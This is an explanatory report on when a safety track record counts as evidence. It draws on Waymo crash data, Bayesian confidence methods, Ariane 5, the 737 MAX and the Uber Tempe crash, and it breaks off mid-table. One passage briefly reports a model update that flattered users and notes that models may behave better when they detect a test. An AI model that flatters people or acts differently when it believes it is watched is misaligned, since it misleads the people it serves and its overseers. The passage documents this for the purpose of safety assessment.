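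But stopping is not always safe. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how a robotaxi from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, drove onto a freeway near San Francisco by mistake in October 2025. It was not qualified for freeways, so it stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver who tried to go round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

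Simulation can supply some of the evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. If the simulations are accurate, these results support the belief that the car is several times safer than human drivers, but not that it is a hundred times safer.

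The prior also has to rest on evidence from outside the record. If engineers became 90 per cent confident because of the car's first 50 million miles, they cannot count those miles again toward the 69 million.

### Waymo's record on injuries

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to the company's own analysis, they had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 183 instead of about 1,024. With this many crashes, chance can explain little of the difference. If the estimate for human drivers is right, the true reduction is probably between 79 and 85 per cent.

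The result has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the kinds of crashes driverless cars and people have, cites Waymo's researchers, who found an 80 per cent reduction after only 7.1 million miles.

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, released its own comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo cars from 2021 to 2024, and counts only crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68 per cent lower than the rate for human drivers in the same areas, which was 4.06.

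| | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's analysis: Waymo / people | Difference | Police-reportable crashes per million miles, IIHS: Waymo / people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | −71% | 1.10 / 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | −90% | 1.56 / 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 | −65% | 1.16 / 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 | −84% | 3.60 / 3.48 | +3% |
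| Atlanta | 0.81 / 6.44 | −87% | not studied | |
| All | 0.67 / 3.77 | −82% | 1.28 / 4.06 | −68% |

Austin's poor result in the IIHS study is based on two crashes in about half a million miles. A true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles could plausibly produce that count, so the result is no evidence that the cars do worse there.

The two analyses are not fully independent, because the IIHS researchers also relied on Waymo's mileage figures and on crash reports that companies file with the federal government. Other robotaxi companies publish little or nothing about their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable rates for them.

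### Choosing the human benchmark

In Waymo's analysis, the injury rate for its own cars varies little between cities, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Much of the variation in the reductions therefore comes from the human benchmark. Waymo weights that benchmark toward the crowded districts where its cars drive most, and raises it to account for unreported injury crashes. The IIHS researchers used police records for the whole urban area, which around San Francisco includes Oakland, and did not adjust for unreported crashes. Their human injury rate for the area is 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's human rate of 6.71.

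A deliberately harsh test compares Waymo's count of its own injury crashes, which includes every alleged injury, with the lower IIHS rates for human drivers. Waymo's rate is still 55 per cent lower overall and 47 per cent lower in San Francisco. The choice of benchmark therefore affects only the size of Waymo's advantage.

Both comparisons use an average that includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, made the same point in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and restricted his conclusion to "a limited scale". An average is the right benchmark for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis. A sober, careful driver choosing between a robotaxi and their own car needs a tougher benchmark, but no one has the mileage figures to calculate it. Waymo has come closest, in a study of insurance claims with the insurer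 Swiss Re. Over 25 million miles, its cars had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models and 92 per cent fewer than all human-driven cars.

Waymo's cars and human drivers also use different kinds of road. Both analyses leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven little, and neither covers snow. On the remaining roads in the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or lower, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars probably spend more of their time on slow streets, where crashes do less harm. They may also drive more at night, when people crash more often, and Waymo has not been able to adjust for the time of day.

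### Crashes that nobody reports

A robotaxi company has to report crashes that a human driver would ignore. In 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile an hour. By one federal estimate, human drivers fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes and an even larger share of property-damage crashes. Waymo's analysis corrects for the unreported injury crashes. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

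To deal with this problem, Teoh and colleagues read the reports and judged each crash themselves. Their result depends on this judgement more than is clear from the headline figure. They set aside 308 of the 372 reports from Waymo's driverless cars as too minor. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 crashes per million miles, well above the human rate.

The difference would disappear, however, only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308. Across all the companies in the study, the reports mentioned police involvement in 16 per cent of the crashes they dismissed as too minor. Adding back 16 per cent of Waymo's dismissed crashes would still leave its rate 44 per cent below the human rate.

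Changes in reporting rules can also create false trends. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, while the company's crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Crashes rose mostly because the fleet grew. The rate probably fell partly because federal rules stopped requiring companies to report the most trivial damage in June 2025.

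### Fault and empty cars

Other drivers seem to cause most of Waymo's crashes. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes that involved an injury or an airbag deployment between August 2025 and March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In the IIHS study, the robotaxi was or may have been the main contributor to only 10 of the 64 crashes.

Removing the crashes that weren't Waymo's fault from its total would still be wrong, because the human total also includes drivers who were hit by someone else. Fault is also a poor guide to safety, because a car that brakes without reason can cause a collision and the police may blame the driver behind. If Waymo's cars did this often, other vehicles should run into them more often than into cars driven by people. The IIHS researchers found that the rate of such crashes was 40 per cent lower for Waymo, but there were only 13 of them,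 so the difference could be due to chance.

Both methods miss some of the harm a badly placed car can do. Police records list only the vehicles that collide, so Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car. The freeway crash near San Francisco seems to fall outside Waymo's comparison for that reason and because it happened on a freeway.

About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. That benefits the city but is not evidence to a passenger that the cars drive well. Airbag deployments are a better measure of the driving, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board. By Waymo's figures, crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82 per cent rarer, so empty seats cannot explain much of the result.

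### Why the record is weaker on deaths

Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counts three fatal collisions involving Waymos by late August 2026. In San Francisco in January 2025, a driver ran into a line of stationary vehicles that included a Waymo. In Arizona that September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn. In Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a pedestrian and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). All three Waymos were empty, and none appears to have been at fault.

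Two of these crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles. They can't be compared directly with the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, because a company's record is based on the number of vehicles involved in crashes, not the number of deaths. In Waymo's example of how counting vehicles changes a rate, two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

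The IIHS data allow a fairer comparison. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance they drove, and they were in two. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time, so the record suggests that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes, but it just misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Meeting that threshold would take about 286 million miles with two fatal crashes, or about 350 million if the Dallas crash counts as well.

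Even this comparison probably makes the cars look too safe, because the human figure includes faster roads where more people die. Waymo itself says it has not driven far enough for a separate result on deaths. The IIHS study could show even less about deaths, since its 50 million miles included no fatal Waymo crash and human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance.

Waymo's figures for serious injuries are much stronger. It had 95 per cent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. But deaths may not have fallen by the same proportion. If they had, Waymo would have expected about 0.3 fatal crashes, with only about a 4 per cent chance of two or more. Fatal crashes may, for example, involve somebody else driving very fast more often than injury crashes do, and a careful robotaxi can do little about that.

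### Logs that do not separate types of failure

A total can hide important kinds of failure. In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall crash rate was far lower than that of human drivers, but its rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly higher. The cyclist rate was based on only three crashes, and Waymo's larger record shows 86 per cent fewer cyclist injuries. Still, nobody could have compared the cyclist rates if the reports had not recorded which crashes involved cyclists.

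Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied this problem for a monitor that checks a driverless car's plans and steps in when it detects danger. Such a monitor can fail by missing a danger or by stepping in needlessly. They found that a log that records failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

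A simple case shows how. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident in a design that misses a danger in 6 of every 100,000 decisions and steps in needlessly in only one of a million. Otherwise, they think, a flaw makes needless interventions as common as misses. The monitor then makes 50,000 decisions and fails four times, with two misses and two needless interventions. Their confidence that the design has no flaw should depend on what the log records:

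| What the engineers use | Confidence that the design has no flaw |
|---|---|
| Four failures of unknown type | 92% |
| Four failures, all assumed to be missed dangers | 99% |
| Two missed dangers and two needless interventions | 5% |

Two needless interventions are strong evidence of the flaw, because a sound design would hardly ever produce them. If the engineers don't know which types of failure occurred, they become slightly more confident in the design when they should become far less confident. If they assume the worst, that both failures were missed dangers, their confidence grows even more, because those are the failures they expected from a sound design. On an aircraft this mistake could be fatal, because a needless intervention may push the nose down, as one did on the A321.

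A useful log records every decision, the type of each failure, the software version and the conditions. Needless interventions are the hardest failures to identify. If a monitor brakes and no crash follows, nobody can see whether the car would have crashed without it, so engineers have to replay the moment in simulation with the monitor switched off. Salako and Muhammad's method assumes the resulting labels are correct, so any error in the simulation carries over into the safety claim.

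## When a past record stops being evidence

Calculations that infer safety from a track record assume that the next trial will be like the earlier ones, with the same system and the same operating conditions. They also assume that the earlier trials could have produced the failure people are worried about. Salako and Muhammad make this explicit by counting results only within what they call an operational slice. One of their examples is a driverless car running version 5.2 of its software on dry city streets by day, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres a second, so the same car travelling at 16 metres a second is in a different slice.

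An assessor has to decide which differences matter, because nobody would have a record if every small difference cancelled it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems for a British defence laboratory, use a distinction from informal logic between rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, and undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument for a claim that may still be true. A crash can rebut a claim of safety, while a change of software or surroundings usually only undercuts the argument for it. Such changes are easy to overlook because nothing has gone wrong yet.

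### Ariane 5

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry's report, attributed the breakup to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way.

The software ran on two inertial reference systems, units that work out a rocket's orientation and movement. One routine aligned the units before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when it was no longer useful, because on Ariane 4 this let engineers restart an interrupted countdown quickly. They had used that feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

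The routine converted a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number could not get that high in the first 40 seconds. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the number passed the limit about 30 seconds after lift-off. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The main computer then read the unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

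Even a hundred times as many Ariane 4 launches would not have been better evidence, because the rule of three applies only if every trial has some chance of revealing the failure. Those launches had practically none.

The engineers could have found the problem before the flight. They had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor, believing their values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project's partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the units against it. Full simulations of the flight used software stand-ins for the units, partly because the engineers considered the real ones already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the actual trajectory and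 reproduced the failure.

### Waymo on the freeway

Waymo's low injury rate was measured on ordinary streets, not freeways. When the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, it said the expansion built on millions of miles in cities, according to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". An engineering director gave construction and police activity as examples.

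Both soon caused problems. Waymo described the first incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. In Phoenix, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

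On 5 November three driverless Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The company stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The state will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

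The type of mistake had changed as well as the road. When Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's serious crashes, the cars' own mistakes were almost always due to excessive caution, whereas driving at speed into a closed lane shows too little. A new type of failure suggests that a system has moved beyond the conditions its record covers, even if the total number of failures has not risen. Waymo found another such failure in floods. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they could not safely cross.

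The months between the June update and the November incidents were weak evidence that the update had worked. The earliest incident in the recall filing came about five months after public freeway rides began, so the old software had also gone a long time without one. A fair comparison would count the closures the cars encountered in each period.

Waymo's record still holds for the streets where Waymo earned it, but it is harder to apply to streets in another city. Research by Waymo, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026), found that human drivers on surface streets were involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often in Memphis as in Boston. A company that moved its cars from Boston to Memphis would need a new human benchmark, and would have to find out whether Memphis streets are also harder for its software. California already requires some reassessment when a service area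 grows. After the state approved a larger area in November 2025, Waymo sought approval for an updated passenger safety plan in its *Advice Letter 0004*.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines had flown versions of the Boeing 737 since 1968. The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines mounted further forward, and these tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added an automatic function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure this angle, and if the reading stayed high, it could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it.

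Boeing sold the MAX as an aircraft that 737 pilots could fly after a short computer course, without simulator training. It also got the regulator to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. On 29 October 2018, a faulty vane reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

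The older 737s' long record was good evidence about the parts they shared with the MAX, but not about MCAS, which they did not have. Pilots could not allow for this difference because they did not know MCAS existed. MCAS was also easier to trigger falsely than the stall protection on the A321 over Spain, which needed two frozen vanes to activate in error.

The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. They switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and finished the flight. Their written report mentioned problems with the speed and altitude readings but not that they had needed to switch off the motor, so the mechanics and the next crew did not learn the most important fact.

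### Updates under the same name

The MAX had a new name to show that it had changed, but a software update can change a system's behaviour without any outward sign. This happened with Waymo's cars around school buses. On 22 September 2025, one slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop sign was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* links the fault to software released from 20 August until a new version came out on 5 November. A parent who had watched the cars behave well around buses until mid-August had a record of software that was no longer running.

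Providers of language models can likewise replace a model without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had started to flatter users excessively. The update had done well in OpenAI's routine tests. A crew that uses a model on someone else's server can guard against this by asking for a fixed version and regularly repeating a set of old questions. If the answers change noticeably more than they usually do between runs, the crew should suspect an update.

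Even the developer may misjudge a difference between versions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes training two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one without some exercises meant to teach it to respect limits. That version did slightly worse in safety tests, but the gap was within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now says that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably made the model less safe.

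A capable model may also act differently when it classifies a situation as a test, and Anthropic warns that models may behave better when they detect one. Assessors should therefore keep test results separate from results in service.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

A system updated every month would never build up much of a record if each update erased it. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that extends conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. The extended method uses the old version's safe operation to support a claim about the new one, assuming the change was an improvement.

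A simplified example makes the role of that assumption clear. Suppose that a diagnostic assistant's record leaves a crew 95 per cent sure that it errs at most once in 1,000 calls. An update arrives, and the crew is 90 per cent sure that the new version is no worse. If both beliefs are true, the new version also meets the limit. The chance that at least one is false is no more than 5 + 10 = 15 per cent, so the crew can be at least 85 per cent sure of the new version before it has made a single call. In general, with confidence *c* in the old version and confidence *φ* that the new one is no worse,

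confidence in the new version ≥ *c* + *φ* − 1.

The crew has to choose *φ* after looking at the old record, because a long clean record suggests that the old version was very good, which makes it harder for the new one to be no worse.

Correct calls by the new version can restore the lost confidence, but the number needed depends on how much a bad update would raise the error rate. Raising confidence from 85 to 95 per cent means multiplying the odds by about 3.35. If any version that broke the limit would err at least once in 100 calls, this takes about ln 3.35 / (0.01 − 0.001), or 134 correct calls in a row. If it might err only once in 500 calls, it takes about 1,200. An assistant with no history would need about 3,000 under the rule of three. Most of the reduction comes from assuming that a harmful update would make errors much more frequent, and the crew needs a reason to believe that.

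Assuming that a new version is no worse than the old one establishes only as much safety as the old version had, even for a repair, where the assumption seems safest. Waymo's June update may well have been no worse than the software it replaced, but that software was bad at construction zones, and cars entered another closure in November.

In another approach, by Bishop and colleagues, operators rely on the new version only a little at first, predict safe operation only for a limited period ahead, and widen its use as failure-free results accumulate. This suits a crew that can keep the old method available for a while.

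### A thousand copies of one system

Suppose 1,000 people do the same job, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of making a certain mistake on any day. Suppose also that 1,000 copies of a program share a fault, and each day there is a one-in-1,000 chance that something such as a lost satellite signal triggers it in all of them.

| | 1,000 people | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
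| Chance of no failures on a given day | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more on a given day | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of no failures in 100 days | Practically zero | 90% |

The averages are the same, but the people regularly make a few mistakes, which their colleagues can deal with, while the copies work perfectly for years and then all fail at once.

A clean record also proves less about copies of an AI system than about people. If 1,000 people or 1,000 copies work for 100 days without a failure, the group has logged 100,000 clean days of work. For the people, the rule of three then limits the daily failure rate to 3 in 100,000. The copies all went through the same 100 days together, so their record limits the daily chance of a shared failure only to 3 in 100.

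Real groups fall between these extremes. People share training and bad habits, and copies of an AI system meet different situations. Waymo estimated that all 3,871 cars in its June recall had the construction-zone defect, but the defect showed only in cars that came upon a closure. When three cars entered the same closure in November, that was closer to one failure seen three times than to three independent failures.

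Shared faults are especially dangerous when one copy is the backup for another. Ariane 5's standby unit ran the same software as the active one and failed about 0.05 seconds before it, for the same reason. Lions blamed a habit of designing only for random hardware failures, which an identical backup protects against. To protect against software faults, a backup has to work differently from the system it replaces.

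Copies have the advantage that a single update can repair them all. Waymo updated every affected car within two weeks, but a bad update can spread just as quickly.

### Whether to keep, discount or restart a record

An assessor should ask these questions about each function separately, because a change can spoil the record for one and leave the others intact.

1. Which version, hardware and settings produced each result? If nobody can tell, restart the record from the first date when somebody can.
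2. Could the earlier trials have produced the failure in question? If not, ignore them for that failure, however many there are.
3. Do the new conditions fall within the range that the log covers? If not, restart the record for the new conditions and keep the old one for the old conditions. Lions recommended listing every assumption the software makes about its inputs and checking the range of every variable.
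4. Can engineers show that the change does not affect this function? If so, keep the record.
5. If the change could affect it, does the new version do at least as well on old cases, and in closed-loop tests with as much real equipment as possible? If so, discount the record by the remaining doubt that the new version is no worse. Otherwise restart it.
6. Does the crew know what changed, and have they practised with it? If not, their past success at catching the system's errors is weak evidence that they will catch the next one.
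7. How many of the results are independent? Where several copies met the same event, count it once.

The people answering these questions often want to keep the record, since restarting it takes time and money. Lions recommended including reviewers from outside the project and having them examine whether the arguments are sound, not just confirm that someone did the checks.

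## Watching the system in service and responding to failures

A crew can learn only part of what it needs to know about a system by testing it before service. The rest comes from use, when a failure can hurt someone. Operators usually limit the danger by using the system on a small scale at first and having people watch it. But a short record without failures justifies only a little more use, and people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right.

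### Introducing a system in stages

Training usually covers what a system does, but a crew also needs to know where it stops working, and seeing it fail helps. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with help from a program that diagnosed faults. Some saw wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the program could be wrong. Later, those who had seen it fail checked more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, though still not all of them.

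The operator can then give the system more authority, one function at a time. A diagnostic assistant might begin by suggesting repairs, then carry them out once the crew approves, and later act alone on faults where a mistake is easy to undo. The operator should write down what evidence each step requires before the previous step begins, because a crew that likes the system will be tempted to accept whatever evidence is available.

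Success in one setting adds only a little to the case for using the system in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a driverless car that moves to a new setting. In its example, the assessor starts 80 per cent confident in the car and 90 per cent confident that the new setting is no harder than the old one. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, confidence in the car reaches 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9 per cent, and it then levels off at a limit set by the starting beliefs.

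### How much more use a clean record supports

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how quickly an operator can expand a system's use. Early use cannot show that a car has fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million miles. They therefore calculate the confidence horizon, which is how much longer the system can run before the chance of any mishap exceeds an agreed limit. Each period without a mishap extends the horizon and so allows more use, which can extend it again. They call this process confidence bootstrapping.

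The assessor has to state one prior belief, the probability *P* that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. If there is such a fault, nobody knows how often it would show itself, so the method assumes the least favourable frequency. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system would have got through all its past use without a mishap. If the planned future use is *k* times as long as the past use, the chance of getting through that as well is

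[*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*],

where *x* takes whatever value makes the result smallest. A fault that showed itself constantly would already have appeared, and one that almost never does so would cause little harm, so the worst fault is somewhere in between. With *P* = 0.92 and *k* = 5, the worst fault had about a 69 per cent chance of staying hidden so far, and the result is 95 per cent. An assessor who is 92 per cent sure that a system has no dangerous fault can therefore be 95 per cent confident of no mishap over five times as much use as it has already had.

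Suppose five driverless trucks work in a mine for two years without a mishap. Their record of 120 vehicle-months supports another 600, enough for the same five trucks to run for ten years. If the operator starts adding ten trucks a month, the fleet will use up those 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. If the operator instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the record always supports more than 15 months of further operation. In both cases, the supported period lengthens again as the trucks accumulate use without mishaps.

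Deployment on public roads has to start more slowly. In another of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an assessor is 80 per cent sure that a car's accident rate is no higher than a figure close to the human average, and wants 90 per cent confidence that no mishap will occur. That gives *k* = 3, so one car can run for a month, three cars the next month and nine the month after. Those 13 vehicle-months then support 39 more, or just over four months for nine cars. Each step carries up to a 10 per cent chance of a mishap, but the total risk over this early period cannot be much more than the assessor's initial 20 per cent doubt.

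Airliners may offer a precedent. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), flight tests might provide only about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had already made 62 million. The tests can help support a claim about the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months, but not one about a whole lifetime. Experience from the first six months then supports a claim about the next six, when the fleet is larger.

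Bootstrapping confidence from past safe use cannot make up for a weak prior. To be 95 per cent confident that a system will run safely for a hundred times as much use as it has already had, an assessor must start about 95 per cent sure that it has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think such a prior is plausible for a simple safety monitor in a factory or mine, but not for the software of a car that drives anywhere. They also assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, so a summer without mishaps does not support a forecast for winter. A single mishap destroys the confidence, which is reasonable early on but too strict for a large, mature fleet.

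The first cars on a public road also raise a fairness problem, because confidence in their safety rests mostly on the developer's prior belief, and the pedestrians around them have not agreed to the risk. An operator should therefore review near misses, known faults and the rest of the safety argument before expanding, and should stop if a month brings ten near misses, even without a crash.

### Why people stop watching

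When a system has only a short track record, operators often rely on a person to catch its mistakes. This works worst with the systems that seem most reliable. Someone who checks every answer from a program that errs once in 1,000 will usually find nothing wrong for weeks, and has other work to do.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two related problems. Complacency means monitoring a system less closely than its failures require, and it appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias means using the system's output in place of other evidence, so that people miss problems it did not report or follow wrong advice. Both affect experts as well as novices, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent them. Adding a second person does not reliably prevent automation bias either.

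In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while a program monitored the engines. When the program's reliability varied, they caught 82 per cent of its failures, but when it stayed constant, they learned to look elsewhere and caught only 33 per cent. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists returning control to the operator from time to time as one remedy that experiments support.

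Studies of AI assistants have also found that people can rely on them too much. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even for the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 46 per cent. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with 181 recruiters, those with a better AI made less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with a worse one.

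Seeing a system make errors does not always stop people from relying on it too much. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, but only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately introduced AI errors. Participants' stated trust fell modestly after the errors, and their reliance fell even less. One experiment is weak evidence, but it is a reason to watch what crews do after a failure as well as ask them how much they trust the system.

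### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually full account of how the safeguards failed.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered an emergency. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, in case the alarm was false, and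 to brake hard only if that would prevent the crash. The company was relying on the operator in the driver's seat to act.

The operator had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

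Uber had made this complacency more dangerous. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried one person to watch the road and another to record events. The company then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Some of the fleet's record therefore came from cars with two people, and that part of the record was weaker evidence that one person was enough.

A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone reported a violation. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017.

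Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they probably overstate how well the system would have performed.

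### What to add to a human watcher

An automatic check avoids the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. Salako and Muhammad describe a guardrail made of a checker, which approves or rejects each action the main software plans, and a simple fallback, which takes over after a rejection. The Ariane 5 failure shows why the checker has to work differently from the software it checks, and ideally it uses different sensors too. Testers also have to test the checker and the main software together, because the checker's value depends on which mistakes the main software makes.

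Logs let people judge the checker afterwards. Salako and Muhammad recommend deciding in advance what makes an intervention necessary, and applying that rule without looking at the checker's score. They cite a large American trial of crash warnings in which vehicle data was recorded ten times a second alongside video. Analysts could use these records to separate valid warnings from false ones and to find dangers the system had missed.

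Someone should also review a random sample of ordinary operation, because errors that nobody noticed will not appear in a list of takeovers. Even a small sample helps. If an operator uses a phone on one shift in five, a review of ten random shifts has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of those shifts. Airports go further by inserting false images of weapons into luggage scans, which keeps screeners attentive and measures how many threats they miss.

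The people who use the system will notice things that no log records, but they will keep quiet if a report can be used against them. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others in aviation since 1976, and someone who promptly reports an accidental breach of the rules can usually avoid a penalty. A report is useful only if it includes what the next crew needs to know. The night before the Lion Air crash, a crew saved a 737 MAX but did not include the step that had saved it in their report.

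### When to reopen a safety claim

An operator who sees a few more failures than expected has to decide whether they mean anything. Suppose a crew accepted a guardrail on the understanding that it would intervene needlessly about once in 100 hours, and it has now done so six times in 200 hours. The expected number was two. If needless interventions occur independently at the accepted rate, the chance of six or more is

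1 − *e*⁻²(1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5!) ≈ 1.7 per cent.

That is unlikely enough to justify reopening the claim, but it does not prove that the guardrail has become worse. The first thing to check is whether the six were separate, since one loose connector could have caused them all in an afternoon.

The 1.7 per cent applies to a single check. An operator who applies the same rule every 200 hours will eventually reopen a true claim. The table shows how the choice of threshold affects this.

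| Needless interventions in 200 hours that reopen the claim | Chance of a false alarm at one check | Chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks | Chance of noticing at one check that the rate has tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
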